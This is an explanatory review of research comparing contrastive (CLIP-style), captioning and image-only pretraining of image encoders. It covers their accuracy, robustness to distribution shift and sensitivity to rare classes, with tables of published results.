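In a transfer test, a researcher might fit a probe on labelled flower photographs and test it on others from the same dataset. The task differs from the encoder's training task, but the probe faces no distribution shift. Santurkar and colleagues call these results "out-of-distribution", so readers may confuse them with results from tests such as ImageNetV2.

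Suppose that captions improve an encoder enough to raise the accuracy of a classifier built on it from 60% to 70% on ImageNet. On the invented trend line from the first section, its accuracy on the shifted set would rise from 45.2% to 56.2%. That 11-point gain would be useful to anyone choosing a model, but effective robustness is zero in both cases because the classifier has only moved along the line.

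Fang and colleagues' NoCLIP also learned from labels derived from captions, so it was not an image-only model in Santurkar and colleagues' sense. It is possible both that captions make an encoder more accurate across many tasks and that a model without a text encoder is about as robust for its accuracy.

Most of the matched comparisons on larger web collections also leave natural distribution shift untested:

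| Study | Shared training images | Image-only method | What the researchers measured | Natural distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues (2022) | 15 million, YFCC | SimCLR, then caption-derived labels | Accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions | Yes |
| Santurkar and colleagues (2022) | Up to 2 million, from COCO, CC or YFCC | SimCLR | Linear probes on 12 other datasets | No |
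| Mu and colleagues (2021) | 15 million, YFCC | SimCLR | Linear probes and fine-tuning, mainly on ImageNet | No |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 2 billion, MetaCLIP | DINOv2 and MAE | Questions about images, in 16 benchmarks | No |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 10 million, DataComp | DINO | Linear probes, and questions about images | Yes, on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 |

### Fifteen million photographs and two ways of testing

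Mu and colleagues trained models on YFCC-15M that allow a similar comparison with vision transformers of three sizes. Fang and colleagues later used two of these models. SLIP combines the two losses, applying the caption loss to one copy of the image at each step and SimCLR's loss to two strongly altered copies. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in %, first with a linear probe and then after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels.

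| Image encoder | SimCLR | CLIP-style | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (22 million parameters) | 58.1 / 79.9 | 59.3 / 78.2 | 66.4 / 80.3 |
| ViT-B (86 million) | 64.0 / 82.5 | 66.5 / 80.5 | 72.1 / 82.6 |
| ViT-L (307 million) | 66.7 / 84.0 | 70.5 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 84.2 |

With linear probes, the models trained on captions score 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than the image-only model. Santurkar and colleagues also found that captions helped, but by a larger margin. With fine-tuning, the image-only model scores 1.7 to 3.0 points higher, and the two smaller CLIP-style encoders do worse than networks that start from random weights. So whether captions teach better features depends partly on how the features will be used. Linear probes test how well an encoder already separates the classes, while fine-tuning tests how good a starting point its weights are for further learning.

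Mu and colleagues altered images differently for the two methods, but they also tested how the alterations affected the CLIP-style ViT-B. SimCLR's full set of alterations lowered the model's linear-probe accuracy from 66.5% to 65.2%, while colour changes and blurring alone raised it to 68.5%. In the COCO study, the full set added almost 13 points of transfer accuracy. Strong alterations may help mostly when a dataset is small enough to overfit, although the milder alterations used for comparison also differed between the two studies.

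SLIP beats both of its component methods on every measure in the table. It raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 5 points at each model size, and stronger image alterations alone did not reproduce that gain. Another variant applied SimCLR's loss to a separate set of 15 million YFCC photographs and did just as well, scoring 72.0% on the linear probe. The image-only loss therefore helps the encoder even when it is computed on different photographs from the captioned ones.

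SLIP's advantage may depend on a weak baseline. *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (2023) tested several combinations of CLIP's loss with ideas from image-only training and found that these combinations beat a basic CLIP-style model but not one with a stronger training recipe. Altering both the images and the text recovered most of the improvement that earlier methods had claimed, which fits Santurkar and colleagues' finding that varied captions help. *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale* (2023) reported a negative result for another combination, masked autoencoding with language supervision.

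This matters for robustness because SLIP was the only YFCC model family that kept some effective robustness under Shi and colleagues' stricter measure. It is an open question whether a CLIP-style model with a stronger training recipe would keep as much.

Mu and colleagues also found that linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on the pretraining images. A SimCLR ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels reached 74.5%, while one pretrained on YFCC-15M reached 64.0%. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Comparing an image-only model trained on ImageNet with a CLIP-style model trained on web images can therefore be misleading.

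### Two billion images

In the largest matched comparison, Fan and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on 2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of OpenAI's data collection method. They trained DINOv2 on the images alone. Like SimCLR, DINOv2 learns by matching altered views of an image. They used each method's published training recipe, and every model in the main comparison processed 2 billion images during training.

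To test an encoder, the researchers froze it, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the combined model to answer questions about images. They then tested the model on 16 benchmarks covering general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and visual judgements such as counting or depth. The table gives the average score.

| Parameters in the image encoder | CLIP-style | DINOv2 | CLIP-style minus DINOv2 |
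|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | +3.3 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | +2.3 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | +1.5 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | −0.3 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | −0.9 |

The CLIP-style models hardly improve with size, while the image-only models improve steadily and overtake them. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the lead of captions over SimCLR in linear probes grew with network size. Their networks were far smaller, and the image-only method, the images and the test were also different, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the opposite trends.

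More training helped the image-only models too. The 7-billion-parameter encoder's average rose from 53.9 to 55.2 when it processed 8 billion images in training instead of 2 billion. This is more evidence that the plateau in Santurkar and colleagues' results is specific to SimCLR with a ResNet-50 trained on a few million images.

The encoders are good at different things, which the averages don't show. At 7 billion parameters and 2 billion training images, the CLIP-style model averages 35.3 on the four text and chart benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for DINOv2. On the four visual benchmarks, DINOv2 averages 61.5, compared with 55.4 for the CLIP-style model.

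Even the weakness of image-only models in reading text seems to come partly from the choice of training images. Fan and colleagues filtered the collection down to the 1.3% of images with charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter DINOv2 on those for the same number of steps. It scored 40.4 on text and charts, up from 26.8 without the filtering and above the 36.1 of a CLIP-style model of the same size. The CLIP-style model trained on the whole collection, so this comparison doesn't hold the images fixed. But the result shows that an encoder can learn to represent written text without captions.

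These tests differ from image classification. The language model adds its own knowledge, and the researchers trained it on millions of image-text examples before testing. On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues report that their best image-only encoder reached 86.5% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 86.4% for a published MetaCLIP model. But that MetaCLIP model is not one of the matched CLIP-style models, and it processed 12.8 billion pairs during training.

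### Similar accuracy, different features

Liu and colleagues worked at a smaller scale but included a test of natural distribution shift. Their CLIP-style and DINO models had nearly the same linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and lost nearly the same amount on ImageNetV2. Both models used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes, which may suit one method better than the other. Santurkar and colleagues had instead searched for the best settings for each method.

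The CLIP-style model and DINO were equally accurate on ImageNet, but not on every other dataset. The CLIP-style model scored 74.7% on car models and 52.3% on bird species, while DINO scored 54.1% and 43.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that language is especially useful for fine distinctions, but the evidence is mixed. DINO was 2 points ahead on flower species in the same experiment. In Santurkar and colleagues' results for 2 million CC images, captions helped most on everyday objects (17.2 points on Caltech-256) and least on birds (3.4 points on Birdsnap).

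Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one encoder represented as very similar and the other did not. The CLIP-style encoder tended to group images with the same kind of object or the same written words, even when the style differed, while DINO tended to group images with similar colours and styles. When each was connected to a language model, the two encoders did about equally well on general questions, reasoning and charts, but the CLIP-style encoder scored 47.5% on benchmarks that require reading text in images, compared with 40.0% for DINO. Replacing CLIP's loss with a related one, or its text encoder with a large pre-trained language model, did not improve results.

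Two papers from 2026 suggest something similar about other kinds of language supervision. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compared encoders pretrained to write captions with encoders pretrained to predict labels, and found differences in their features that classification accuracy did not reveal. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language models to guide training on labels, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so the method may have improved accuracy in general rather than robustness.

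An encoder that groups a sketched dog with a photographed one should have an advantage on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues tested natural shift only on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, whose images closely resemble the originals in style, so their comparison was unlikely to detect this advantage. Testing the same two encoders on sketches and renditions would be more informative, preferably with a classifier not trained on ImageNet photographs.

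## Does it matter whether a model matches captions or writes them?

A model can also learn to encode images by writing their captions word by word. On the same web images, this captioning objective produces encoders about as accurate as CLIP-style training does. Their robustness is much less certain. The best available evidence comes from tests on ImageNet variants in one paper's appendix, and the results depend on the type of classifier and the size of the model.

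### A loss without negative pairs

A captioner has an image encoder and a text decoder, a network that predicts the next word from the image and the words so far. For an image $x$ with caption words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The decoder assigns a probability to each word in a fixed vocabulary, so the wrong answers are other words rather than other images' captions. The loss uses no negative pairs, and its value for one image does not depend on the rest of the batch.

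A captioner can classify an image by computing the probability of each class name as a caption and picking the most probable. This is slow because the captioner has to score all 1,000 ImageNet class names for each of the 50,000 validation images, or 50 million scores in total, while CLIP encodes the names once and reuses the vectors. The alternatives are to fit a probe to the captioner's frozen image encoder, or to train a text encoder to match that image encoder afterwards.

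Scoring also measures something slightly different from CLIP's similarity. The probability of a text $y$ given an image can be split into two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

An ideal captioner's score for a caption combines how common the text is regardless of the image with how much the image raises its probability. An ideal CLIP-style model's score reflects only the second, because its negatives are drawn from the same captions as its positives, so a caption that is common among the positives is equally common among the negatives. A captioner may therefore favour common class names over rare ones, even if its image encoder is just as good as the CLIP-style model's.

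### OpenAI's first attempt

OpenAI initially tried to train CLIP as a captioner, using a set-up similar to VirTex, a captioning model that Desai and Johnson introduced in 2020. Radford and colleagues report that this approach was hard to scale efficiently. The captioner learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler bag-of-words model, which predicted the words in a caption but ignored their order. Replacing prediction with contrastive matching, while keeping the bag-of-words text, made learning another four times faster.

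Only the second step isolates the effect of matching captions instead of predicting their words. Radford and colleagues' explanation is that the exact words are hard to predict because web text about similar images varies so much.

The comparison is based on the number of training images rather than compute. The captioner's language model alone used twice as much compute as its ResNet-50 image encoder, so the captioner would probably have been even further behind at equal compute. The comparison also used zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which reflects how efficiently a model learns to classify from text but does not measure its robustness.

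### The same billion images

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*. They trained captioners and CLIP-style models on the same billion images with English captions from WebLI, a Google web collection, and each model saw 9 billion examples. Nobody had used a CLIP-like model to filter the pairs. The base-size captioner had 192 million parameters and took 454 chip-hours per billion examples, while the CLIP-style model had 197 million parameters and took 444 chip-hours.

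They also changed how the captioner learns. In ordinary captioning, the decoder can guess many later words from earlier ones. After "the Eiffel", for example, it hardly needs the picture to predict "Tower", so that word teaches the image encoder little. In parallel prediction, the decoder sees none of the caption and has to predict every word at once from the image:

$$\ell_{\text{parallel}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x).$$

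Unlike a bag-of-words model, a model trained with parallel prediction must also put each word in the right position. CapPa uses parallel prediction for a random 75% of examples and ordinary captioning for the rest. This mix raised ImageNet accuracy from 57.2% to 59.1%, measured with linear probes fitted to ten labelled images per class.

The table compares CapPa with CLIP-style models trained in batches of about 16,000. CapPa used batches half that size because larger ones did not help it. The attention probe learns how much to weight each part of the image before classifying, while the linear probe on a captioner weights all parts equally.

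| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16, CLIP-style | ViT-B/16, CapPa | ViT-L/14, CLIP-style | ViT-L/14, CapPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with the text network from training | 64.1 | 52.7 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Zero-shot, with a text encoder trained afterwards | 70.0 | 70.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Linear probe, ten images per class | 59.7 | 59.1 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Linear probe, all training images | 80.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
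| Attention probe, all training images | 82.6 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 85.8 |

CapPa is far behind only when it classifies by scoring class names, and that gap shrinks from 11.4 to 7.4 points as the network grows. Most of the captioner's weakness in zero-shot classification therefore seems to come from the decoder or the scoring rather than the image encoder. But the added text encoder was trained with a contrastive loss on 12 billion further examples, so the second row does not measure captioning alone.

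The choice of network also explains part of OpenAI's result. In shorter runs of 900 million examples, a plain captioner trailed the CLIP-style model in zero-shot accuracy by 15.1 points with a ResNet-50 but by 8.4 points with a ViT-B/16. CapPa and the CLIP-style model again had comparable accuracy with probes trained on few images when both models were trained on LAION-400M.

### Attributes and word order

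Captioners did much better than CLIP-style models at telling a correct caption from an altered one, such as one that calls a large truck small. On the four parts of the ARO benchmark, which tests attributes, relations and word order, the plain captioner scored 87% to 99%, compared with 37% to 53% for the CLIP-style model.

Most of the captioner's success on shuffled captions doesn't depend on the image. Tschannen and colleagues also trained a decoder without images, and it scored 84% to 99%. Shuffled captions are usually unlikely sentences, so the $\log p(y)$ part of the captioner's score is often enough to reject them.

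SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, has more plausible wrong captions:

| Change to the caption | CLIP-style (%) | Plain captioner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object, attribute or relation | 82.0 | 88.2 |
| Swap two objects or attributes | 63.2 | 84.0 |
| Add an object or attribute | 81.9 | 98.9 |

A later control makes the SugarCrepe evidence for captioning less convincing. Tschannen and colleagues take their results on this test as strong evidence, and write that a model without images does no better than chance on it. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, gave the test to language models with image encoders but replaced each picture with an unrelated one. The models still chose the right caption in about 65% of replace and swap items, where chance is 50%. Brown and colleagues left the "add" items out of their average because they can be answered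 from the text alone. The added words nearly always make the wrong caption less probable, and one wrong caption describes a "lush brick store front", which is odd whatever the picture shows.

The 21-point lead on swaps is harder to dismiss, because CLIP-style models tend to treat a caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order. But the advantage is in comparing sentences, and ImageNet class names seldom depend on word order.

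### Later comparisons

Brown and colleagues also ran the cleanest recent comparison of the two objectives. They trained the same 400-million-parameter image encoder with each objective, using the same MetaCLIP images and web captions and the same total compute. Linear probes on the frozen encoders, with 50 labelled images per class, reached 73.0% on ImageNet after CLIP-style training, 72.0% after plain captioning and 69.6% after CapPa. An image-only encoder reached 61.5%.

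This result matches Tschannen and colleagues' finding that captioning is competitive, but not their finding that parallel prediction improves it. The two teams used different images, optimisers and amounts of training, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

Captioning's advantage in answering questions about images also looks smaller in the newer work. Tschannen and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, and their captioning model, CapPa, scored 62.2% on questions that require reading text in an image, compared with 56.5% for the CLIP-style model. Brown and colleagues instead kept training the encoder together with a language model. When the language model had 1.7 billion parameters, encoders first trained with plain captioning averaged 48.3 on 16 question-answering benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for CLIP-style training. An encoder with no earlier training scored 49.0 at the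 same total compute. Joint training seems to have largely made up for differences in what the encoders had learned beforehand.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a less direct test in *OpenVision 2*, a family of image encoders. They removed the text encoder and contrastive loss from an earlier model and kept only captioning. Training a ViT-L/14 took 57 hours instead of 83, and the score on TextVQA, another test of reading text in images, rose from 57.7 to 59.0. But they also trained the new model only on machine-written captions and hid about two-thirds of the image from the decoder. In separate tests, using machine-written captions instead of web text added about 5 points on TextVQA, and hiding part of the image added about 3. Either effect is larger than the 1.3-point difference between the two versions, so the result is weak evidence about the loss itself.

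The better objective may also depend on the task. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) compared contrastive learning and captioning on chest X-rays. It found captioning better on most tasks when the loss applied to the whole image, but concluded that the ranking depends on the spatial scale. Many newer models use both objectives. SigLIP 2, for example, combines them, as *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* (2025) notes.

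### Are captioners as robust?

Tschannen and colleagues list accuracies on four of the five shifted test sets in their appendix. They did not fit a baseline trend, so the clearest comparison is between models with equal ImageNet accuracy. With attention probes, the two models' ImageNet accuracies are nearly equal. Each cell below gives the CLIP-style model's accuracy (%), then CapPa's. Both base-size models used a batch size of about 8,000.

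| Encoder and probe | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, attention | 82.2 / 82.0 | 71.5 / 72.3 | 72.9 / 80.9 | 34.3 / 41.5 | 49.0 / 50.1 |
| ViT-L/14, attention | 85.9 / 85.8 | 76.7 / 76.8 | 84.9 / 86.1 | 57.4 / 54.5 | 58.2 / 56.6 |
| ViT-B/16, linear | 79.8 / 78.3 | 69.0 / 66.5 | 71.9 / 67.7 | 38.0 / 22.1 | 49.8 / 43.7 |
| ViT-L/14, linear | 84.2 / 83.0 | 75.0 / 73.1 | 83.8 / 81.1 | 59.1 / 41.6 | 60.2 / 53.8 |

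With attention probes, the base-size captioner looks more robust than the caption-matching model, by 8.0 points on ImageNet-R and 7.2 on ImageNet-A. With the larger encoder, it leads by only 1.2 points on ImageNet-R and trails by 2.9 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, where the usual trend is tightest, the two models are within a point of each other at both sizes.

With linear probes, CapPa trails CLIP-style models by 16 to 18 points on ImageNet-A and about 6 on ObjectNet, far more than its slightly lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. But switching the same frozen encoders from a linear to an attention probe raises the base-size captioner's ImageNet-A accuracy from 22.1% to 41.5% and lowers the CLIP-style model's from 38.0% to 34.3%. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the probes might favour different encoders because CLIP-style training ends in a linear layer, while a captioner's decoder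 reads the parts of the image through attention.

These results have no error bars, and some of the differences are probably noise. With another type of probe, two CLIP-style models differed only in batch size, and the one that scored half a point higher on ImageNet scored 3.0 points lower on ImageNet-R. The base-size CapPa's leads are larger than that. But the plain captioner scored only 0.4 points below CapPa on ImageNet and 9.2 points below it on ImageNet-A, so the variant of captioning may matter as much as the choice between captioning and matching.

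All of these probes learned from ImageNet labels, and training on those labels tends to reduce CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* found that a significant part of that robustness usually survives fine-tuning on ImageNet, so the test still has some value, but it could easily understate or miss a difference between the objectives.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to report effective robustness for captioning models and CLIP-style models trained on the same images. Feuer and colleagues cite CoCa, a 2022 model, as evidence that other vision-language losses also produce strong robustness. But CoCa combines captioning with a contrastive loss, so its robustness may not come from captioning.

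The missing experiment would train a matching model and a captioning model on the same image-caption pairs, with the same image encoder and compute. Running it on both ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M would allow comparison with Fang and colleagues' results, which cover matching and classification but not captioning. Training each model at several sizes and for several lengths of time would show how accuracy under distribution shift changes with ImageNet accuracy for each objective, over a shared range of ImageNet accuracy. Repeated runs would show how much of any gap between the objectives is noise.

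The classifiers should not learn from ImageNet labels, except on ImageNet-Captions, where the images come from ImageNet. Each captioner could classify by scoring class names, and the frozen image encoders from both kinds of model could also be paired with a new text encoder trained on the same image-caption pairs. Tschannen and colleagues have already built classifiers with an added text encoder, and these score within a point of each other on ImageNet, so testing them on the five shifted sets would be a first step that takes little work. If a captioner were less robust when scoring class names but not with the added text encoder, the likely cause would be its decoder rather than its image features.

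## Does contrastive training cope better with rare classes?

So far, robustness has meant keeping accuracy when the test images change, but a model can also be robust to uneven training data, where some classes have far more images than others. Web collections are very uneven, as the caption-derived labels for YFCC-15M showed. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP-style models depend less on class frequency than ordinary classifiers do. The training objective is part of the reason, and an ordinary classifier can get much of the same benefit without any text.

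Coping with rare classes is a separate property from effective robustness. A model could recognise rare and common classes equally well in photographs and still fail on sketches. In the slides *A study of CLIP on model robustness and data imbalance*, Wen (2024) accordingly treats the two as different questions.

### How closely does accuracy follow frequency?

Wen and colleagues searched the captions of six web collections for ImageNet class names to measure how frequent each class is. For each of 41 public CLIP-style models trained on those collections, they then calculated how strongly a class's frequency correlates with its accuracy and with the number of test images the model assigns to it. Every class has 50 images in the ImageNet validation set, so a classifier that is not biased towards frequent classes should show almost no correlation between frequency and number of predictions.

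The researchers used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw counts. The most common class therefore counts the same whether it has ten thousand images or ten million. Ordinary correlation failed on the most uneven collections, even after they took logarithms.

Class frequency correlated less strongly with accuracy in CLIP-style models than in supervised classifiers, and it hardly correlated with how often the CLIP-style models predicted each class. The correlations also tended to be weaker for models trained on larger datasets.

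Frequency still matters. Udandarao (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency adds about the same number of points to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports the same pattern after sorting the ImageNet classes into 25 groups by their frequency in LAION-400M. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used the frequencies of individual objects to predict CLIP's accuracy on combinations of objects absent from its training data.

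The two sets of findings are compatible, because averaging over groups of classes reveals a trend that is hard to see among individual classes. When Wen and colleagues grouped classes by frequency, accuracy on the rare ones was also lower on average, but it varied widely. By their count, 29 ImageNet classes occur fewer than ten times in the captions of YFCC-15M. A CLIP-style model trained on that collection still got at least half of the test images right for 12 of these classes, and its accuracy averaged 48% across all 29. It even scored 48% on the kuvasz, a Hungarian dog breed that their search never found in the captions. Wen and colleagues warn that the search may have missed some captions, in which case these results overstate how well the model handles rare classes.

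### The same images, two training tasks

The public models differ from ordinary classifiers in many ways, so Wen and colleagues also trained about 400 models on ImageNet-Captions and LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million LAION images whose captions match ImageNet classes. The CLIP-style models and the supervised classifiers used the same ResNet-50 image encoder and mild cropping. The researchers also gave the classifiers a final layer like CLIP's, which scores classes by cosine similarity with a learned temperature.

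Wen and colleagues did not match the training recipes, which differed in the same ways as in Fang and colleagues' experiment. For example, the CLIP-style models used AdamW and the classifiers used stochastic gradient descent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may contribute to the result, since other research has found that Adam copes better with very uneven data.

One of the CLIP-style models learned only from template captions, but its predictions were still much less biased towards frequent classes than the classifier's. Richer language cannot explain that difference, so Wen and colleagues looked for a cause in the training task.

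### Which classes compete at each step?

An ordinary classifier compares every training image with all 1,000 classes. In CLIP-style training an image competes only with the captions in its batch, and a batch leaves some classes out. If all classes were equally common, a batch of 1,024 images would contain on average

$$1000\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1024}\right) \approx 641$$

of them. Wen and colleagues report about 600 for ImageNet-Captions, where the classes are not equally common.

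This matters most for rare classes. Suppose a class accounts for one image in 100,000. In ordinary training, it is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the other 99,999, so training mostly pushes its score down. In CLIP-style training, its name appears only when the batch contains one of its images, which happens in about 1% of batches of 1,024. It is then a wrong answer for only the other 1,023 images.

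Wen and colleagues tested this idea by training the supervised classifier on a subset of the classes at each step. They applied cross-entropy only to the classes present in the batch, plus enough randomly drawn classes to reach a set number. This made the classifier about as robust to uneven class frequencies as the CLIP-style model trained on templates. Smaller subsets reduced the bias more, while medium-sized ones also raised accuracy. About 100 classes worked best on ImageNet-Captions. Object detection researchers already used a similar technique, called federated loss.

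The experiment is strong evidence that the objective matters, because the images, labels, optimiser and network stay the same and there is no text encoder. The classifier depends less on class frequency only because it compares fewer classes at each step.

### Leaving classes out, or weighting them?

The number of competing classes may not be the whole explanation. CLIP's batches had about 600 classes, while the best supervised subsets had only 100. Wen and colleagues also found no noticeable effect from larger batches, although a batch of 4,096 would cover about 983 of 1,000 equally common classes.

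Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, give an explanation that does not depend on leaving classes out. They study a supervised loss that compares an image's class with $k$ others, drawn at random in proportion to their frequency. This imitates a contrastive batch, in which a common class may occur several times. They prove that, as $k$ grows, the loss approaches an existing remedy for uneven data called balanced softmax. Apart from terms that do not depend on the model, it is

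$$\ell = -\log \frac{\pi_y \exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_c \pi_c \exp(w_c \cdot h)},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. Without the factors $\pi$ this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

If two classes make up 99% and 1% of the training images, a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns to score the common class higher by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ on a picture that looks equally typical of both. With balanced softmax, the factors $\pi$ account for the 99-to-1 ratio during training, so the model learns equal scores. Predictions at test time use these scores without the factors, so they don't favor the common class. For the same reason, an ideal CLIP-style model's scores don't depend on how common a caption is.

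Wang and colleagues tested the losses on uneven versions of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest:

| Loss | Uneven CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Uneven CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.2 | 37.7 |
| Contrastive-like, 10 draws | 74.3 | 40.6 |
| Contrastive-like, 200 draws | 74.6 | 42.6 |
| Contrastive-like, 2,000 draws | 75.9 | 44.1 |
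| Balanced softmax | 76.1 | 43.8 |

More draws generally helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas Wen and colleagues got better results with fewer classes. These results need not conflict, because the two studies sample classes differently. Wen and colleagues include each class at most once, so using all 1,000 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues let common classes repeat, and more draws reflect class frequencies more accurately. CLIP's batches also allow repeats, so weighting by frequency may explain CLIP better than leaving classes out. However, the CIFAR models are supervised classifiers, and neither study separated the two effects in a CLIP-style model.

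### Text, variety and scale

The training task explains only part of the pattern. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP-style models became more accurate and less dependent on class frequency when captions combined more of the Flickr title, description and tags. They attribute this to more descriptive text. But a caption that combines more fields is also more likely to name the class, so the gain may come partly from better labels.

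One test of image variety used several LAIONet subsets of about 450,000 images each. Looser filtering left more varied images within each class and weakened the link between class frequency and accuracy. But the filter can also change how many images each class has, so it is hard to attribute the weaker link to variety alone. Giving LAIONet the same class frequencies as ImageNet-Captions also weakened the link, so very uneven data still harms CLIP-style models.

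Accuracy also rose, and dependence on frequency fell, as the training set grew from about 100,000 LAIONet images to all 3.26 million. Using OpenAI's text encoder with frozen weights improved both, but fine-tuning it removed most of the benefit, and a frozen RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, made the results worse. The benefit apparently comes from text vectors already matched to images. Fang and colleagues found that the same frozen encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is another sign that the two properties are separate.

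Adding images of untested classes can also make a model less dependent on class frequency. A CLIP-style model trained on all of YFCC-15M depended less on it than one trained on only the 2.9 million photographs whose captions named ImageNet classes. A supervised classifier cannot use the other photographs without labels for them. ImageNet-Captions has such labels, and there adding images of untested classes reduced the dependence for both kinds of model. Feuer and colleagues had found that a classifier's accuracy collapsed when they added classes with caption-derived labels. The difference suggests that noisy labels caused at least part of that collapse, although one experiment measured dependence on class frequency and the other measured accuracy.

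### Classes with one image, or none

Wen and colleagues then cut some ImageNet-Captions classes to a single image or removed them from training. A CLIP-style model trained from scratch failed on these classes, so contrastive training alone was not enough. A model that used OpenAI's frozen text encoder recognised them much better.

A supervised classifier could reach a similar level only if it used frozen vectors from OpenAI's text encoder as its class weights and also trained on random subsets of classes. The frozen vectors alone helped very little. A likely reason is that in ordinary training a class with no images is a wrong answer at every step, so the image encoder learns to avoid that class's vector. Wen and colleagues drew the extra classes in proportion to their frequency, so a class with no images would never be drawn.

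This result depends on language, unlike the result of the earlier subset experiment. The removed classes were new to the image encoder, but OpenAI's training data for the text encoder probably included them.

### The same technique without labels or text

DINO, the image-only method from earlier sections, has a weakness similar to an ordinary classifier's. It learns a large set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and trains the network to match different views of an image to the same ones. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024) showed that many prototypes become redundant. Encouraging more diverse prototypes especially helped on uneven data with fine-grained classes.

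Wen and colleagues instead used a random subset of the prototypes at each step. They trained a ResNet-50 on LAIONet and averaged linear-probe scores over 12 other datasets:

| Training images | Prototypes in total | Prototypes used per step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 60.8 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAIONet | 16,384 | 16,384 | 57.1 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 1,024 | 58.0 |
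| LAIONet | 65,536 | 4,096 | 59.1 |
| LAIONet | 65,536 | 16,384 | 60.0 |

Random subsets recovered 3.3 of the 4.1 points that DINO lost by training on LAIONet instead of ImageNet. Reducing the number of prototypes alone recovered only 0.4. The training used neither captions nor labels, so the technique works without language. The table reports transfer accuracy and does not show whether rare classes gained most. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) found that a different remedy brought gains on rare classes too, but that too much prototype diversity made DINO unstable.

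### Contrastive losses can still fail on uneven data

Not every contrastive loss protects rare classes. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) trained SimCLR on two sets of 115,846 ImageNet images. SimCLR scored 20.8 when the classes were equally common and 13.7 when some were more common than others.

Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together images with the same label, can do even worse. In the two-class tests of *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025), it beat weighted cross-entropy by over 10% when the classes were balanced but fell behind once the smaller class made up less than about 20% of the images. At 5% or less, its accuracy was 50–60%, close to guessing. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to the many negatives from common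 classes, which distort the features. Also, when there are only two classes, a batch can leave out at most one.

Recent theory also suggests that imbalanced data weakens contrastive training. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a small transformer learns a feature less strongly the rarer it is. *Uncover the Balanced Geometry in Long-Tailed Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that uneven data can also reduce the separation between classes in CLIP, and proposes an improved method that groups the training data into clusters and spaces these evenly. Wen and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a comparison with ordinary cross-entropy.

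### Could this explain CLIP's effective robustness?

Better recognition of rare classes probably explains little of CLIP's robustness. ImageNet and its shifted versions share their classes, so recognizing rare ones better should raise accuracy on both and move a model along the usual trend line. Wen and colleagues did not measure effective robustness, but their correlations for the public CLIP-style models looked much the same on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet.

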